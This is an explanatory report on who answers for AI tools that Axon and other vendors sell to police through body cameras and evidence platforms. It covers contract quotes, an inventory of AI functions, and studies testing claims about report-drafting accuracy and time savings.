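# Accountability for AI sold to police through body camera and evidence platforms

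## What evidence platforms do and who answers for the AI in them

A body-worn camera is a camera on a police officer's uniform that records video and sound. The companies that sell these cameras usually also sell an evidence platform, a cloud service in which a police department stores, searches, shares and logs its recordings and other digital evidence. In recent years they have added AI that transcribes and searches recordings. They have also added report-drafting software, which writes a first draft of a police report from recorded sound or an officer's dictation, and footage-review software, which analyzes recordings to rate or flag officers' conduct.

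The vendor decides how this software works, what it records about itself and when it changes, but the police department answers to the public for the results. Most of the difficulties in buying, approving and auditing these systems come from this split, which is easiest to see by following a single recording.

### From the street to the prosecutor

An officer starts the recording, usually by pressing a button, under rules the department has written. Equipment can also start it. Axon, the largest American vendor, also makes the Taser stun gun, and a sensor in the Taser's holster can switch the camera on when the officer draws the weapon. This detail comes from *In re Axon VieVu Antitrust Litigation* (Kirsch, 2025), a federal judge's ruling on a suit that three local governments brought against Axon. Kirsch took the governments' factual claims as true to decide whether the suit could go ahead,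 so the detail is their account, not a court finding.

Body cameras used to do little more than record. In October 2026, Axon (2026) announced the Axon Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, and said that the Pro version would keep gaining AI functions as they became available. The vendor's software will therefore affect events before the footage leaves the scene.

Later the officer puts the camera in a dock, and the footage goes to the evidence platform, such as Axon Evidence. The department decides who may open the file. The vendor decides what the software can do with it and how much detail goes into the chain of custody record, the history of who has handled the evidence. Another company may own the machines. Axon said in a 2020 prospectus that it served Axon Evidence customers from third-party cloud storage providers. Axon says its newest products keep agencies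 in control of their data. That may well be true of who sees a recording, but agencies can have that control without controlling the software that reads it.

If the department uses report-drafting software, the platform turns the sound into a transcript and the transcript into a draft. The officer edits the draft, signs it and files it in the records management system, the database that holds the department's official reports. Another company often makes this system. In its annual report for 2025, Axon (2026) counted more than 50 firms selling such systems. The platform's vendor can also supply it. A Baltimore police spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner in May 2026 that Axon had spent four years designing that department's records system. One vendor there therefore supplies the camera, the evidence platform and the records system.

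The prosecutor receives the report along with access to the recording, decides whether to bring charges, and passes the evidence on to the defense. Lawyers on both sides often lack the time to watch the footage. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) found that most public defenders, with dozens of clients at once, could not work through the footage and present it in court. A study of AI for police video, *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026), cites a year-long trial in London in which 814 officers made 48,281 recordings, totaling 12,212 hours, which prosecutors were reportedly often unable to view. Axon's chief executive says the company's body cameras have recorded over 60 million hours in total, and people will watch only a small fraction of that. For most purposes they rely on the written report instead, so an error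 in it can pass through several stages of a case before anyone checks it against the recording.

### The vendors

Axon took in $2.8 billion in 2025, 43% of it from software and services. Its package of AI products, the AI Era Plan, brought in about $750 million in bookings in its first full year. The chief executive, Rick Smith, told shareholders in writing that everyone has access to the most advanced AI models, and that the equipment officers already wear sets Axon apart.

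Axon's broadest competitor is Motorola Solutions, which Axon lists as a rival in cameras, evidence software, records systems and report drafting. Motorola's drafting tool checks the officer's account against sources such as 911 audio and camera footage. According to Motorola Solutions (2026), the tool also logs every suggestion the AI makes.

Some specialist vendors sell no cameras. Truleo became known for footage-review software, which sorts and flags transcripts of officers' encounters with the public, at a reported price of about $50 per officer per month, according to Popular Science's *Police are paying for AI to analyze body cam audio for ‘professionalism’*. The police chief of Alameda, California, showed Michigan Public (2024) how he used it to look up an assessment of one officer's traffic stop. Truleo has since moved into report drafting and virtual assistants for investigators and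 chiefs, and in a 2025 press release it claimed more than 1,100 agencies as users. Such a specialist depends on other vendors' systems for footage and records, and it may also rely on an AI developer. In an announcement that Police1 carried, Truleo stressed its alignment with the standards of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Estimates of Axon's share vary with the source and what is counted. The Baltimore police say that more than 80% of major city departments in the United States use Axon cameras. The local governments suing Axon, which include Baltimore, give a similar figure for December 2019, when 47 of the 59 big-city agencies with camera contracts had contracts with Axon and 7 had contracts with Motorola, its nearest competitor. They estimate Axon's share of the whole US market for body camera systems at 85% by output or revenue.

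GovernmentGPT, a startup, gave a still higher but less trustworthy figure when it alleged that Axon supplies over 94% of American law enforcement agencies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona dismissed its suit in *GovernmentGPT Incorporated et al v. Axon Enterprise Incorporated et al*. The figure probably goes back to Axon's 2020 claim that it had customer relationships with 17,000 of the country's 18,000 agencies, or 94%. But a department that buys only Tasers is also a customer, and 94% of agencies can't be using Axon's cameras, since by the local governments' account only about half of American departments use body cameras at all.

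None of the usable figures comes from a neutral party. The Baltimore police gave theirs while defending a purchase, and the local governments are suing Axon for damages. They have opposite reasons to make Axon look large, but their figures for big cities agree, so "about four in five" seems a fair working estimate. Law360's *Township of Howell, Monmouth County, New Jersey v. Axon Enterprise, Inc* reported that the judge dismissed most of the suit in early 2025 but let the claim of a body camera monopoly continue.

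Concentration affects accountability as well as price. When one company serves four in five big-city departments, its engineers' decisions about what the software logs, or whether it keeps a draft, become the practice of most large police forces. A department that dislikes those decisions cannot easily switch vendors. The local governments allege that Axon's cameras work only with Axon's evidence software, and Baltimore's police officials argued against switching partly because they would have to retrain thousands of officers.

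### Four questions, and an invented case

Accountability here depends on who must explain a decision, to whom, from what records, and what happens if the explanation is poor. The answers are fairly clear when an officer writes a report unaided. The officer must explain it to a supervisor, and perhaps later to a court under oath, using the recording, any notes and memory. If the explanation fails, the case may collapse and the officer may face discipline.

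Suppose two officers stop a car at night and find a bottle of pills under a seat. The driver says nothing. One officer remarks to the other, over the traffic, "Knew about the pills the whole time." The software transcribes the words correctly but attributes them to the driver, so the draft report includes the sentence "The driver stated that he knew about the pills." The reporting officer, who has three other reports to finish, corrects a street name but misses the false statement and signs. A prosecutor reads the report and charges the driver. Some weeks later, a defense lawyer plays the recording and hears that an officer made the remark.

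The officer can explain what she checked before signing, but not why the software attributed her partner's words to the driver. Her department can explain why it allowed the software for drug cases, how it trained her, and whether it kept the AI's unedited draft. Without that draft, nobody may be able to show whether the false sentence came from the software or from the officer. The vendor knows how the software tells speakers apart, how often it fails on noisy recordings, and whether an update the week before made it worse. If the vendor rents its language model from an AI developer, that developer also has part of the explanation.

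In this case, the answers to the four questions no longer point to the same party. The officer must give the explanation but lacks the records she would need. The vendor has the best technical records, but it owes explanations mainly to its customer, the department, and only as far as the contract requires. The department may not know what to ask. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that most police departments have nobody on staff with the expertise to judge whether AI-written reports are reliable. The consequences fall first on the driver and then on the officer, and the vendor may face none.

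Current technology often makes the mistake in the story. Mustafa and Husain tested four AI systems on 27 published body camera recordings from the United Kingdom, 118 minutes in total. The system that did best on five of their six measures still attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. That figure is not an error rate for any product on sale, because no police force uses that system and they chose the recordings as a stress test, with too many severe incidents and too few routine ones to be representative. The test does show that transcribing words correctly and identifying the speaker correctly are separate problems.

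Mustafa and Husain also propose three conditions for using such AI in policing: people can trace each AI-generated claim to the footage, the AI's failures are visible, and people can contest its claims. The first would have helped the driver. If the sentence about the pills had linked to the matching seconds of video, the officer could have heard her partner's voice before she signed. But all three conditions mostly address the question of records. They don't settle who has to listen when someone contests a claim, or what happens to whoever got it wrong.

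Footage-review software raises the same questions for the officers it evaluates. If it gives a traffic stop a low score, the officer will want to know why, and the supervisor may have only the score. Mustafa and Husain cite research on two American police departments that routinely used a system for analyzing body camera audio without anyone assessing its accuracy.

### Who can demand an explanation

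Elected officials get the earliest chance to intervene, because they control the money. In most cities the council approves the spending, but in Baltimore a five-member board does. In May 2026 the board approved a ten-year, $153 million contract with Axon by three votes to one, with one abstention. The council president and the comptroller, the only two members who do not work for the mayor, withheld their support, and both objected to the lack of competing bids. The contract gives the police two years to test the cameras' AI functions before deciding whether to buy them. The city and the department are to write the rules for AI during that test, so the board voted before it could read them.

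State legislatures can pass laws that bind every police department in the state and, through the departments, influence how vendors design their products. *Axon trades tasers for tech in software and AI push* (Covering Companies, CUNY, 2025) describes two such laws from 2025. Utah requires notice when police use AI to generate a report. California requires this too, and also requires departments to keep the first draft. The article suggests that Axon would probably have to adapt its drafting product, Draft One, to comply, or stop offering it in those states.

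Once a system is running, oversight falls to people who can look inside the department. A civilian oversight body is a board, commission or office outside the police chain of command that reviews police policy or conduct. Some can only recommend, while others can compel documents and testimony. An auditor or inspector general checks whether the department follows its own rules and spends money as approved. Both depend on the records the department and its vendor have kept, and on getting access to them. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, an outside evaluation of Truleo by scholars at Vanderbilt and New York University, argues that the law leaves many of the critical choices about body cameras to the police, and that AI review of footage will never reach its potential while police keep sole control of the recordings. It proposes treating the footage as "civic data" that the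 public owns.

Prosecutors and courts deal with accountability through individual cases. A prosecutor can question a report, refuse to rely on it, or tell a department to change how it writes them. A judge can order the police to hand over records, exclude evidence, and hear the officer testify under oath. Courts can also supervise a whole department through a consent decree, a binding agreement to reform. The police in Aurora, Colorado, were under one over racial bias and excessive force when they planned to adopt Truleo, software meant to help supervise officers. A court can also call a vendor to account directly, as the antitrust suit against Axon shows, though that suit concerns prices and competition, not whether the AI is accurate.

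Axon has its own advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of community leaders and academics. The company calls the council independent and says it gives the board insight and helps with product reviews. Axon can reject the council's advice, so the council does not satisfy the fourth question.

The press cannot impose anything, but it can publish what the others have missed, often by using public records requests. Vendors take its coverage seriously. Axon warns investors that negative publicity could reduce its sales, and believes that this has happened before. In November 2025, CUNY's Covering Companies reported that the backlash over AI had not affected Axon's profits or share price.

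## Listing the AI functions in a contract

People can demand an explanation of an AI function only if they know the department has bought it. Axon's quotes list AI functions among cameras, docks and batteries, and some functions arrive after the customer has signed. Anyone approving or auditing the system therefore has to list its AI functions first.

### Reading the quote

A council usually sees the total and the discount first. An Axon quote for Sparks, Nevada, lists a 60-month total of $4,570,392.92 and savings of $1,801,345.08, which implies a list price of about $6.37 million and a discount of about 28%. These figures don't show how much of the money pays for AI.

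A quote that Axon (2025) prepared for the police in Flagstaff, Arizona, is detailed enough to work that out in part. The total is $3,313,438.14 before tax, also over 60 months. Most of it, $2,381,328, buys 120 licenses for a bundle called the Officer Safety Plan 10 Premium, at $330.74 per license per month. Two AI products are priced separately from the bundle. Unlimited transcription costs $16.93 per license per month, and the report-drafting software Draft One costs $52.89. Together they cost $502,686 over five years, or about 15% of the total.

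That 15% is a minimum, because the bundles also include AI tools that have no separate price. The delivery schedule, several pages later, lists the bundles' contents. The Officer Safety Plan includes Redaction Assistant, which helps staff find and blur faces and other details before releasing a video. It also includes Auto-Tagging, which labels recordings and has since gained an AI version. Another bundle, for street cameras, includes software that reads license plates.

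Searching the Flagstaff quote for the word "AI" finds Draft One, some drone-tracking software, a video storage unit and a camera hub, but misses transcription, redaction and license plate reading. A safer method is to go through the delivery schedule line by line and ask Axon whether each software item uses AI and what it does with the department's recordings. Axon's June 2025 release notes give buyers some help by putting an "AI Era Plan" tag on features that use AI (Axon, 2025). But the tag refers to one of Axon's price plans, so a buyer shouldn't assume that it marks AI sold in other bundles.

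The savings stated in a quote also depend on the baseline. Flagstaff's quote lists savings of about $4.3 million, but its total is only $1.2 million below the list price. The larger figure makes sense only against the quote's "unbundled price" of $7.8 million. The discount is about 27% off the list price, or more than half off the unbundled price. Anyone who wants to use a figure like Sparks's 28% should first find out which baseline Axon used.

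### How the functions work

Transcription comes first because most of the other functions depend on it. Software transcribes recordings within minutes, and Axon advertises keyword searches across a department's evidence. Investigators and prosecutors read the transcripts, and other software uses them to produce translations, summaries and draft reports. If a transcript attributes the officer's remark about the pills to the driver, the case summary and the draft report may both repeat the mistake, and a prosecutor would not discover it by comparing them.

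Axon offers two kinds of translation. Auto-Translate converts a finished transcript; it started with Spanish to English, and Axon later added more languages. Axon Assistant, a voice assistant on the body camera, translates aloud during a conversation. Axon's *AI Era Plan Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that police in Tampa use live translation in more than 50 languages and avoid delays that once lasted 20 minutes or more. This helps where no interpreter is available. An interpreter can correct a badly translated transcript before trial, but a live translation error affects the encounter immediately, since a driver may answer a different question from the one the officer asked.

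The assistant also answers questions. It builds partly on Policy Chat, which Axon introduced in its *AI Era Plan Q2 2025 Update* (2025). An officer asks about policies the department has uploaded, and the software answers with a link to the source document. In early 2026 Axon extended the assistant to the department's other data, so an officer can ask aloud for a license plate lookup or for the suspect's description on a call. An officer at a desk can use the link to check the answer, but one who hears the answer at the roadside is less likely to open the document. The answer may also be out of date if the department has left an old policy in the system.

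Two functions search the video. Smart Detection finds and follows human forms, so that an investigator can jump to the moments when people are in view. The unlimited version began in 2025, running automatically on every upload from two Axon camera models, and Axon extended it to more video in August 2026 (Axon, 2026). Attribute Search accepts a description in ordinary language, such as "red backpack", and looks for people wearing or carrying the item. As Axon describes them, neither function identifies people by name, unlike face recognition. An investigator with a good description may still come close to identifying someone, and the results may include other people in similar clothing.

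Tagging can affect whether evidence is kept. When dispatch records are missing or incomplete, AI Auto-Tagging uses related evidence to suggest an ID number, a category and tags, which the officer reviews and confirms. Departments commonly set how long they keep a recording by its category. If an officer accepts the wrong category without checking it, the platform may delete the recording too early, or a later search may miss it.

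Brief One writes case summaries. Axon's *AI Era Plan Q4 2025 Update* (2025) describes short summaries of transcripts, with a list of "moments of interest" linked to the recording. Axon has since also announced summaries of images and documents. The links make it easy to check what a summary includes but are less useful for finding omissions, since a reader has no reason to open a part of the recording that the software didn't select.

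In report drafting, the officer first selects the recordings for the report and can add details by typing or speaking. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then turns the transcript and the added details into a narrative, leaving a gap in brackets where it lacks a detail. The officer deals with the gaps, edits the draft and signs it.

Axon describes Draft One as using the audio and the officer's additions, not the video. If nobody mentions that the driver's hands were on the wheel, the draft will leave it out, even if the video clearly shows it. Axon's *AI Era Plan Q3 2025 Update* (2025) includes tips for officers, such as describing observations aloud during the incident and adding to the account afterward. This gives the software more information, but it also changes the evidence. An officer who says "he's reaching for something" records her interpretation, and the draft may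 present it as something that happened. Details she adds at her desk end up in the same narrative as words from the scene, and a prosecutor may not be able to tell them apart without checking the recording.

Axon has also added checks to Draft One. The software warns officers when a transcript is low quality, though they can still use it. The software also prompts them with questions about the incident, such as the reason for a stop, and lets them play the recording beside the transcript and the draft.

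### The AI Era Plan

Axon sells the AI Era Plan as access to its "current and future AI solutions for a fixed annual cost". CUNY's Covering Companies describes it as an add-on at the highest tier of Axon's bundles. Agencies can also buy the tools individually, according to the company announcement *Unlocking Next-Generation Productivity in the Field With Axon AI* (2025). The plan gives a department a predictable budget and saves it from making a new purchase for every tool as Axon keeps adding functions.

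A department might have joined at the start of 2025 because it wanted transcription and report drafting. By the middle of the year, Axon had added the voice assistant, Policy Chat and the unlimited version of Smart Detection. In the third quarter it added Smart Capture, which scans the barcode on a driver's license with a phone and can then look the person up in police records. It added Brief One in the fourth quarter. In early 2026 it added AI Auto-Tagging and gave the assistant access to department data, and in April Axon (2026) listed Attribute Search in its release notes. Axon was also looking for departments to test Form One, which fills in common forms from transcripts.

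In October 2026 Axon announced Guardian, a set of safety features within the plan. One of them, Escalation Detection, looks for signs of conflict while a body camera is recording and sends an alert to Fusus, Axon's software for combining camera feeds and other data on a map. A person then watches the live video and decides whether the officer needs help. Another feature uses the patrol car's camera to warn an officer when the door of a stopped vehicle opens.

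Escalation Detection works on both the Axon Body 4 and the new Body 5, so a department could add it without buying new cameras. The Body 5 Pro has extra hardware for other AI functions. A close-range lens scans driver's licenses so officers can check for warrants without returning to the car, and the camera sends relevant information to Fusus. Extra speakers make translations easier to hear in traffic, and extra memory lets several AI tools run at once. The choice between the standard and Pro models therefore affects which AI functions a department can use later. Axon had not given general release dates when it announced the camera and Guardian.

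Some of the additions, such as the warnings about poor transcripts and the questions that prompt officers for missing facts, improve the existing report drafting function, and a public debate on each would waste time. Attribute Search and Escalation Detection are new functions. The department in the example wanted help with paperwork, but within two years its plan had grown to include searching video for people by their clothes, and live monitoring of encounters had been announced. A council that approved the plan for report drafting has not considered either of these uses.

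The offer of future features is also legally vague. Axon states in its newsletters that its roadmap is not part of any contract and that it has sole discretion over the release, timing and pricing of features. A department therefore can't rely on getting a promised tool, and it can't be sure of avoiding an unwanted one unless it can switch that tool off.

### Sacramento and the Clackamas County prosecutor

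In November 2026, Sacramento's city council conditionally approved a $17.7 million Axon contract that supplies the police with body cameras, Tasers and Fusus, which also brings in data from license plate readers (Wu, 2026, *Sacramento's $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools*). Council member Lisa Kaplan added conditions, including that the city own all the data from Axon's cameras, that it opt out of Axon's AI training, and that no data go to other agencies or federal authorities by default without a verified investigation. The city still has to negotiate these terms, and if Axon refuses them, the contract returns to the council.

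The conditions mostly concern who owns the data, who receives it and how long the city keeps it. They would limit what happens to a recording after the AI has processed it. A resident could not learn from them whether the police can search video by clothing or use software to draft reports, so Sacramento needs the inventory as well as the conditions.

The district attorney of Clackamas County, Oregon, requested $1,946,228.06 over ten years for "video evidence analysis artificial intelligence tools" (Wentworth, 2026, *Approval of a Contract with Axon Enterprise*). The package, Justice Premier Plus, covers 104 users at $155.95 each per month. Its delivery schedule lists Brief One, Policy Chat, Smart Detection, Redaction Assistant and transcription, but none has its own price. No product name in the quote includes the term "AI", so a county commissioner might not have recognized the purchase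 as AI without the cover letter.

Because the items have no separate prices, the county can't easily tell what it would save by refusing one. It would probably save nothing, since under Axon's terms the company gives no refund or credit if a customer chooses not to use part of a combined offering. The same terms let Axon change a product's features without notifying the customer. The package would receive about 40 quarterly updates over ten years. Wentworth presented these updates as an advantage for discovery and trial preparation, and some of them may well be. In May 2026, a month after the request, Axon (2026) listed AI Case Search, a new tool in its software for prosecutors, as coming soon.

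Signing the quote also commits the county to Axon's Customer Experience Improvement Program, in which the company uses de-identified segments of a customer's content to develop products. Sacramento's demand to opt out of AI training appears to address the same sort of use. The program is in the terms at the end of the quote, so a buyer who reads only the price table would miss it.

The Clackamas purchase also shows that a police department's own contract may not list all the AI that processes its recordings. Most of the prosecutor's evidence comes from the county sheriff, who has a separate contract with Axon. Even if the sheriff's office never used Brief One, the prosecutor could use it to summarize a deputy's recording, and an error in the summary could affect a charging decision. An inventory for the sheriff alone would omit Brief One. A county should therefore make one list for both offices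 and note which office holds each contract.

### An inventory to fill in

The table covers the main functions in Axon's quotes and announcements from 2025 and 2026. "Switch off" means the department can disable the function for everyone, without the vendor's help and without losing functions it wants to keep. An officer's freedom to ignore a tool doesn't count. "Ask" marks an answer the buyer should get from the vendor in writing. The prices are Flagstaff's, per license per month; another customer may pay a different price or get the same function in a bundle.

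| Function | Input | Output | Who relies on it | Can the department switch it off? | Does it have its own price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (Auto-Transcribe) | Recorded sound | Searchable text | Officers, investigators, lawyers, other AI functions | Ask, including which other functions would stop | $16.93 in Flagstaff; none in Clackamas |
| Translation of transcripts (Auto-Translate) | Transcript | Text in another language | Investigators, lawyers | Ask | Ask; part of the AI Era Plan |
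| Live translation (Axon Assistant) | Speech at the scene | Spoken translation | Officer and member of the public | Ask; officers start it by voice | Ask; part of the AI Era Plan |
| Answers to questions (Policy Chat, Axon Assistant) | Question, department policies and data | Written or spoken answer | Officer, often during a call | Ask, separately for policies and other data | None for Policy Chat in Clackamas |
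| Finding people in video (Smart Detection) | Uploaded video | Marked moments with people in view | Investigators, prosecutors | Ask; the unlimited version runs on upload | None in Clackamas |
| Search by description (Attribute Search) | Typed description, stored video | Possible matches | Investigators | Ask, and ask how far back it searches | Ask; part of the AI Era Plan |
| Tagging (AI Auto-Tagging) | Related evidence, any dispatch data | Suggested ID, category and tags | Officers, records staff | Ask; officers confirm each suggestion | Ask; an older license may not include the AI version |
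| Redaction (Redaction Assistant) | Video | Suggested areas to blur | Records staff, people in the video | Ask | None in Flagstaff or Clackamas |
| Summaries (Brief One) | Transcripts, images, documents | Summary and linked moments | Investigators, prosecutors | Ask, for each office that has it | None in Clackamas |
| Report drafting (Draft One) | Transcript, officer's additions | Draft narrative with gaps | Officers, supervisors, prosecutors, courts | Ask, including by type of incident | $52.89 in Flagstaff |
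| License scanning (Smart Capture, Body 5 Pro) | Driver's license | Personal details for a records search | Officer at the scene | Ask, separately for phone and camera | Ask; Smart Capture is part of the AI Era Plan |
| Conflict alerts (Guardian) | Live body camera recording | Alert in Fusus | Staff watching live video, officer | Ask before release | Ask; part of the AI Era Plan |

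## Testing the vendor's claims

An inventory shows what a department would be buying, but not whether the software works. Vendors claim that report-drafting software saves officers time and improves their reports, and that footage-review software makes officers behave more professionally. Researchers have tested all these claims, though mostly in one or two departments at a time and with early versions of the software.

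### Time saved on reports

Axon advertises Draft One with a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that number came from officers' own estimates. Axon's engineers reported a lower figure in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where users claimed to save 21.93 minutes per report, or about 42% of the usual time. An Axon spokesperson told Proof News that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes on 100,000 reports in its first year. That is 22 minutes per report, so the total is probably the users' estimate multiplied by the number of reports, not a separate measurement.

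The best test so far took place in Manchester, New Hampshire, in 2024, before the police there decided whether to adopt Draft One. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the software and 43 to write as usual, and compared the 755 reports the officers wrote. Ian Adams is a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former officer, and Matthew Barter is a lieutenant in the Manchester department. The researchers used the records management system to measure the time from when an officer opened a report to when she submitted it. They registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick a favorable one afterward. They found no significant difference in time between the groups.

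The main analysis found no significant difference, but it was too imprecise to rule out a large one. Officers with Draft One were about 30 minutes faster on average, with a margin of error of about 78 minutes either way. The margin was this wide because of a few extremely long times, presumably from officers who opened a report and then left for another call. Without the 5% of reports that took longest, the control group's average drops from 111 minutes to 47, and the Draft One group is about 3 minutes slower, with a margin of error of about 7 minutes. For ordinary reports, then, the trial is consistent with a saving of perhaps 4 minutes at most, which rules out 22 minutes, let alone 82%. A comparison using a full year of reports (6,084) also found no effect.

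Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, and much of the work on a report is data entry, with a separate record for every witness, suspect and piece of property. Draft One writes only the narrative, so it may well speed up that part without noticeably shortening the whole job. A department that wants more officers on patrol needs the whole job to take less time. The trial also covered only one department, and the officers were new to the tool and had trained on it with a 17-minute video, so any savings that come with practice might not have appeared.

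Even so, 48% of the officers who had used Draft One said in a follow-up survey that it had saved them time (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Writing at the speed of hype*). Officers who hadn't used it held similar views of its speed and quality, which suggests that the answers reflected expectations at least as much as experience. Barter told Proof News that the software leaves an officer with less thinking to do, and that this "feels like time savings". In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science, Adams warned police chiefs that their staff may love the tool and praise its speed while the department's records show no saving.

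KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) quotes the police chief of Heber City, Utah, as saying that a report that could once take an hour now takes about 10 minutes. He may be right about some reports, but the timestamps in Manchester did not support the same kind of estimate, which is a reason to be careful with such figures.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the deputy chief said the department had hoped to save significant time but didn't. Officers spent the time they gained reviewing the drafts, and had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud. As far as its public statements show, Anchorage did not assign officers at random, so its trial is weaker evidence than Manchester's, but the results agree.

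A smaller trial in Utah shows how much time savings can depend on one setting. Six patrol deputies in Summit County used Draft One for 90 days, though not for major incidents or possible felonies. The sheriff's office had turned on an option that inserts obvious errors into every draft, which the deputy must find and correct before continuing. A sergeant told The Park Record that the office considered this check essential, that it made the time savings less impressive, and that the office would not pay for the software (*Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software*, 2025). Heber City was testing Draft One with the option off, and its chief had not heard of it. If a department measures time savings with the checks off and turns them on after buying, its measurements won't reflect how it uses the software.

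Critics of AI-drafted reports often also cite a figure of 18.5 extra minutes per incident. It comes from Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, an Open University study of the police in Hertfordshire, England. The study tested a different kind of tool, ADA, which drafted witness statements for victims of domestic abuse from their video calls with officers. When officers used ADA, calls that led to an investigation ran 6 minutes longer and the paperwork afterward took 48 minutes more. For calls that involved no crime, the increases were 2 and 12 minutes. The 18.5 minutes appears to be an average of the total increases for the two types of call, weighted by the roughly 11% of calls that needed a statement.

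That figure is weaker evidence than Manchester's. The police force supplied the data, the calls were not assigned at random, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird considered the number of ADA incidents too small for firm judgments about time saved in writing. If officers used ADA on longer cases, the software would look slower than it is. The study's interviews are more useful. Officers with dyslexia or other difficulties in writing were the most enthusiastic and estimated the largest time savings, while skilled writers spent longer correcting the drafts. An average near zero, like Manchester's, could therefore include some officers who save a lot of time and others who lose time.

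### Quality and accuracy

Axon's evidence on quality comes from its own study, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*. The company recruited 24 outside reviewers with backgrounds in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion. They rated 59 narratives that officers had written alone and 59 that officers had edited from Draft One's drafts, without knowing which was which. On a scale of 1 to 5, the Draft One narratives scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). The two sets scored about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

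Accuracy was not one of the five categories. The false sentence about the pills in the earlier example would do well on this test, since it is neutral and coherent and uses the right terms. Axon also reports that Draft One used fewer "very active" verbs, such as "run", for what suspects did, and suggests that this may better protect the presumption of innocence. It may, but this result doesn't measure accuracy either, and if the suspect did run, a milder verb makes the report worse.

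The statistics are also weaker than Axon's summary implies. Axon compared existing reports instead of assigning the tool at random, so the officers who used Draft One may already have been better writers. With five categories, a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.01, which neither of the two favorable results meets (p = 0.033 and 0.019). Kulkarni and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study as covering 113 pairs of reports, but each group had only 59 reports. The 113 seems to be a count of ratings.

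Adams later led a blind test with 92 police supervisors, ranked sergeant or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They made 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomized trial, 20 of which had involved Draft One. Their guesses about which reports these were proved no better than chance. Overall they rated the two kinds of report about equally, but they gave the AI-assisted ones significantly lower scores for accuracy (p = 0.038). In comments published by the ACLU, Adams described the effect as a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

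The correction that weakens Axon's results would make this one statistically insignificant too, since accuracy was one of six ratings and its p-value was 0.038. Adams also calls the measure "perceived accuracy", which is different from checking a report against the recording. So the study is decent evidence against the claim that Draft One improves reports, but only suggestive evidence that it makes them less accurate.

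Supervisors approved about 22% of the reports on first reading, whether or not AI had helped to write them. After the Manchester trial, Adams and colleagues had suggested that better drafts might save time later because sergeants would send fewer reports back. The equal approval rates don't support this. They also count against the ACLU's reading of the study, that AI doesn't fool experienced managers, because the managers rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy but approved them just as often. In the Manchester survey, supervisors who knew about the software had said that reports were better and more complete. That improvement disappeared when supervisors didn't know which reports AI had helped to write.

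Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI and found factual errors that mattered, according to the project's organizer, who described the results for the Federation of American Scientists. In one assault case, the input recorded that the victim had not gone to a medical facility and gave no reason, but the AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. Error rates differed between products and between types of report. The team also asked experienced officers to correct reports containing planted errors, and the officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers were taking part in a university exercise and had no training in editing AI text, so they might do better at work, but they might also do worse when they have other reports to finish.

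The best-known error, an AI-drafted report in which an officer turned into a frog, is harmless by comparison. Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told his city council about it in late October 2025, and news stories since then differ on which department and film were involved. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* says it happened to a Heber City officer, and quotes a sergeant there who said *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Sever later told The Park Record that he had read the report himself and that it came from the police in West Jordan, where his son-in-law works. He said the report also included a magic book that granted wishes, and that the film was a Harry Potter one. His account fits the dates better, because Heber City's own trial of AI report-writing software began in November, after he had spoken to the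 council. Neither article establishes which company's software wrote the report.

Whichever film was playing, the software treated speech from a television as part of the incident. Any officer would notice the frog in the draft. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have included a threat or a confession that nobody in the room had made, and that error could be harder to notice.

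The inventions in Hertfordshire were of this more plausible kind. ADA's error log includes an invented description of a woman's height and hair, and an invented statement that the weather was clear and nothing blocked the witness's view. In another statement, the officer wrote that the woman's partner knocked the phone out of her hand as she called for help, but ADA wrote that he took it and disconnected the call. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird ask whether an officer under time pressure would check such a detail. They also found that the developers removed most of the inventions as the pilot went on, and recommended that the force continue with a second version.

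None of these studies tested a drafting product that runs on a 2026 model. The Manchester trial used a version of Draft One built on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Axon's study dates from 2024 at the latest, and Hertfordshire tested the first version of ADA. The closest evidence is Mustafa and Husain's stress test, which covered recent models but not report writing. In that test, 13.6% of the events reported by the best system overall had no support in the recording, and every system did worse on noisy audio.

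Newer models are much more capable and very likely make fewer mistakes with a given transcript, but they might not have saved Manchester's officers any time. If a better model receives only sound, it still can't describe what nobody said aloud. Officers would also still have to fill in the property records. Axon's planned form-filling tool might save more time than a better draft would. Kulkarni and colleagues also mention that Axon designed the system to let it swap in different language and transcription models. Any trial result therefore applies to a version that Axon may already have replaced.

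### Footage-review software

The most impressive result for footage review comes from Aurora, Colorado, where incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% over six months in which software reviewed every minute of footage from 220 officers. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* took the figure from a summary by researchers at the University of South Carolina and Clemson University. By the time it came out, the department had already stopped using the software. The researchers also ran an experiment in Richland County, South Carolina. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026), which reports on randomized trials in two large agencies, describes the findings as "mixed but positive", so another department shouldn't expect a 57% drop.

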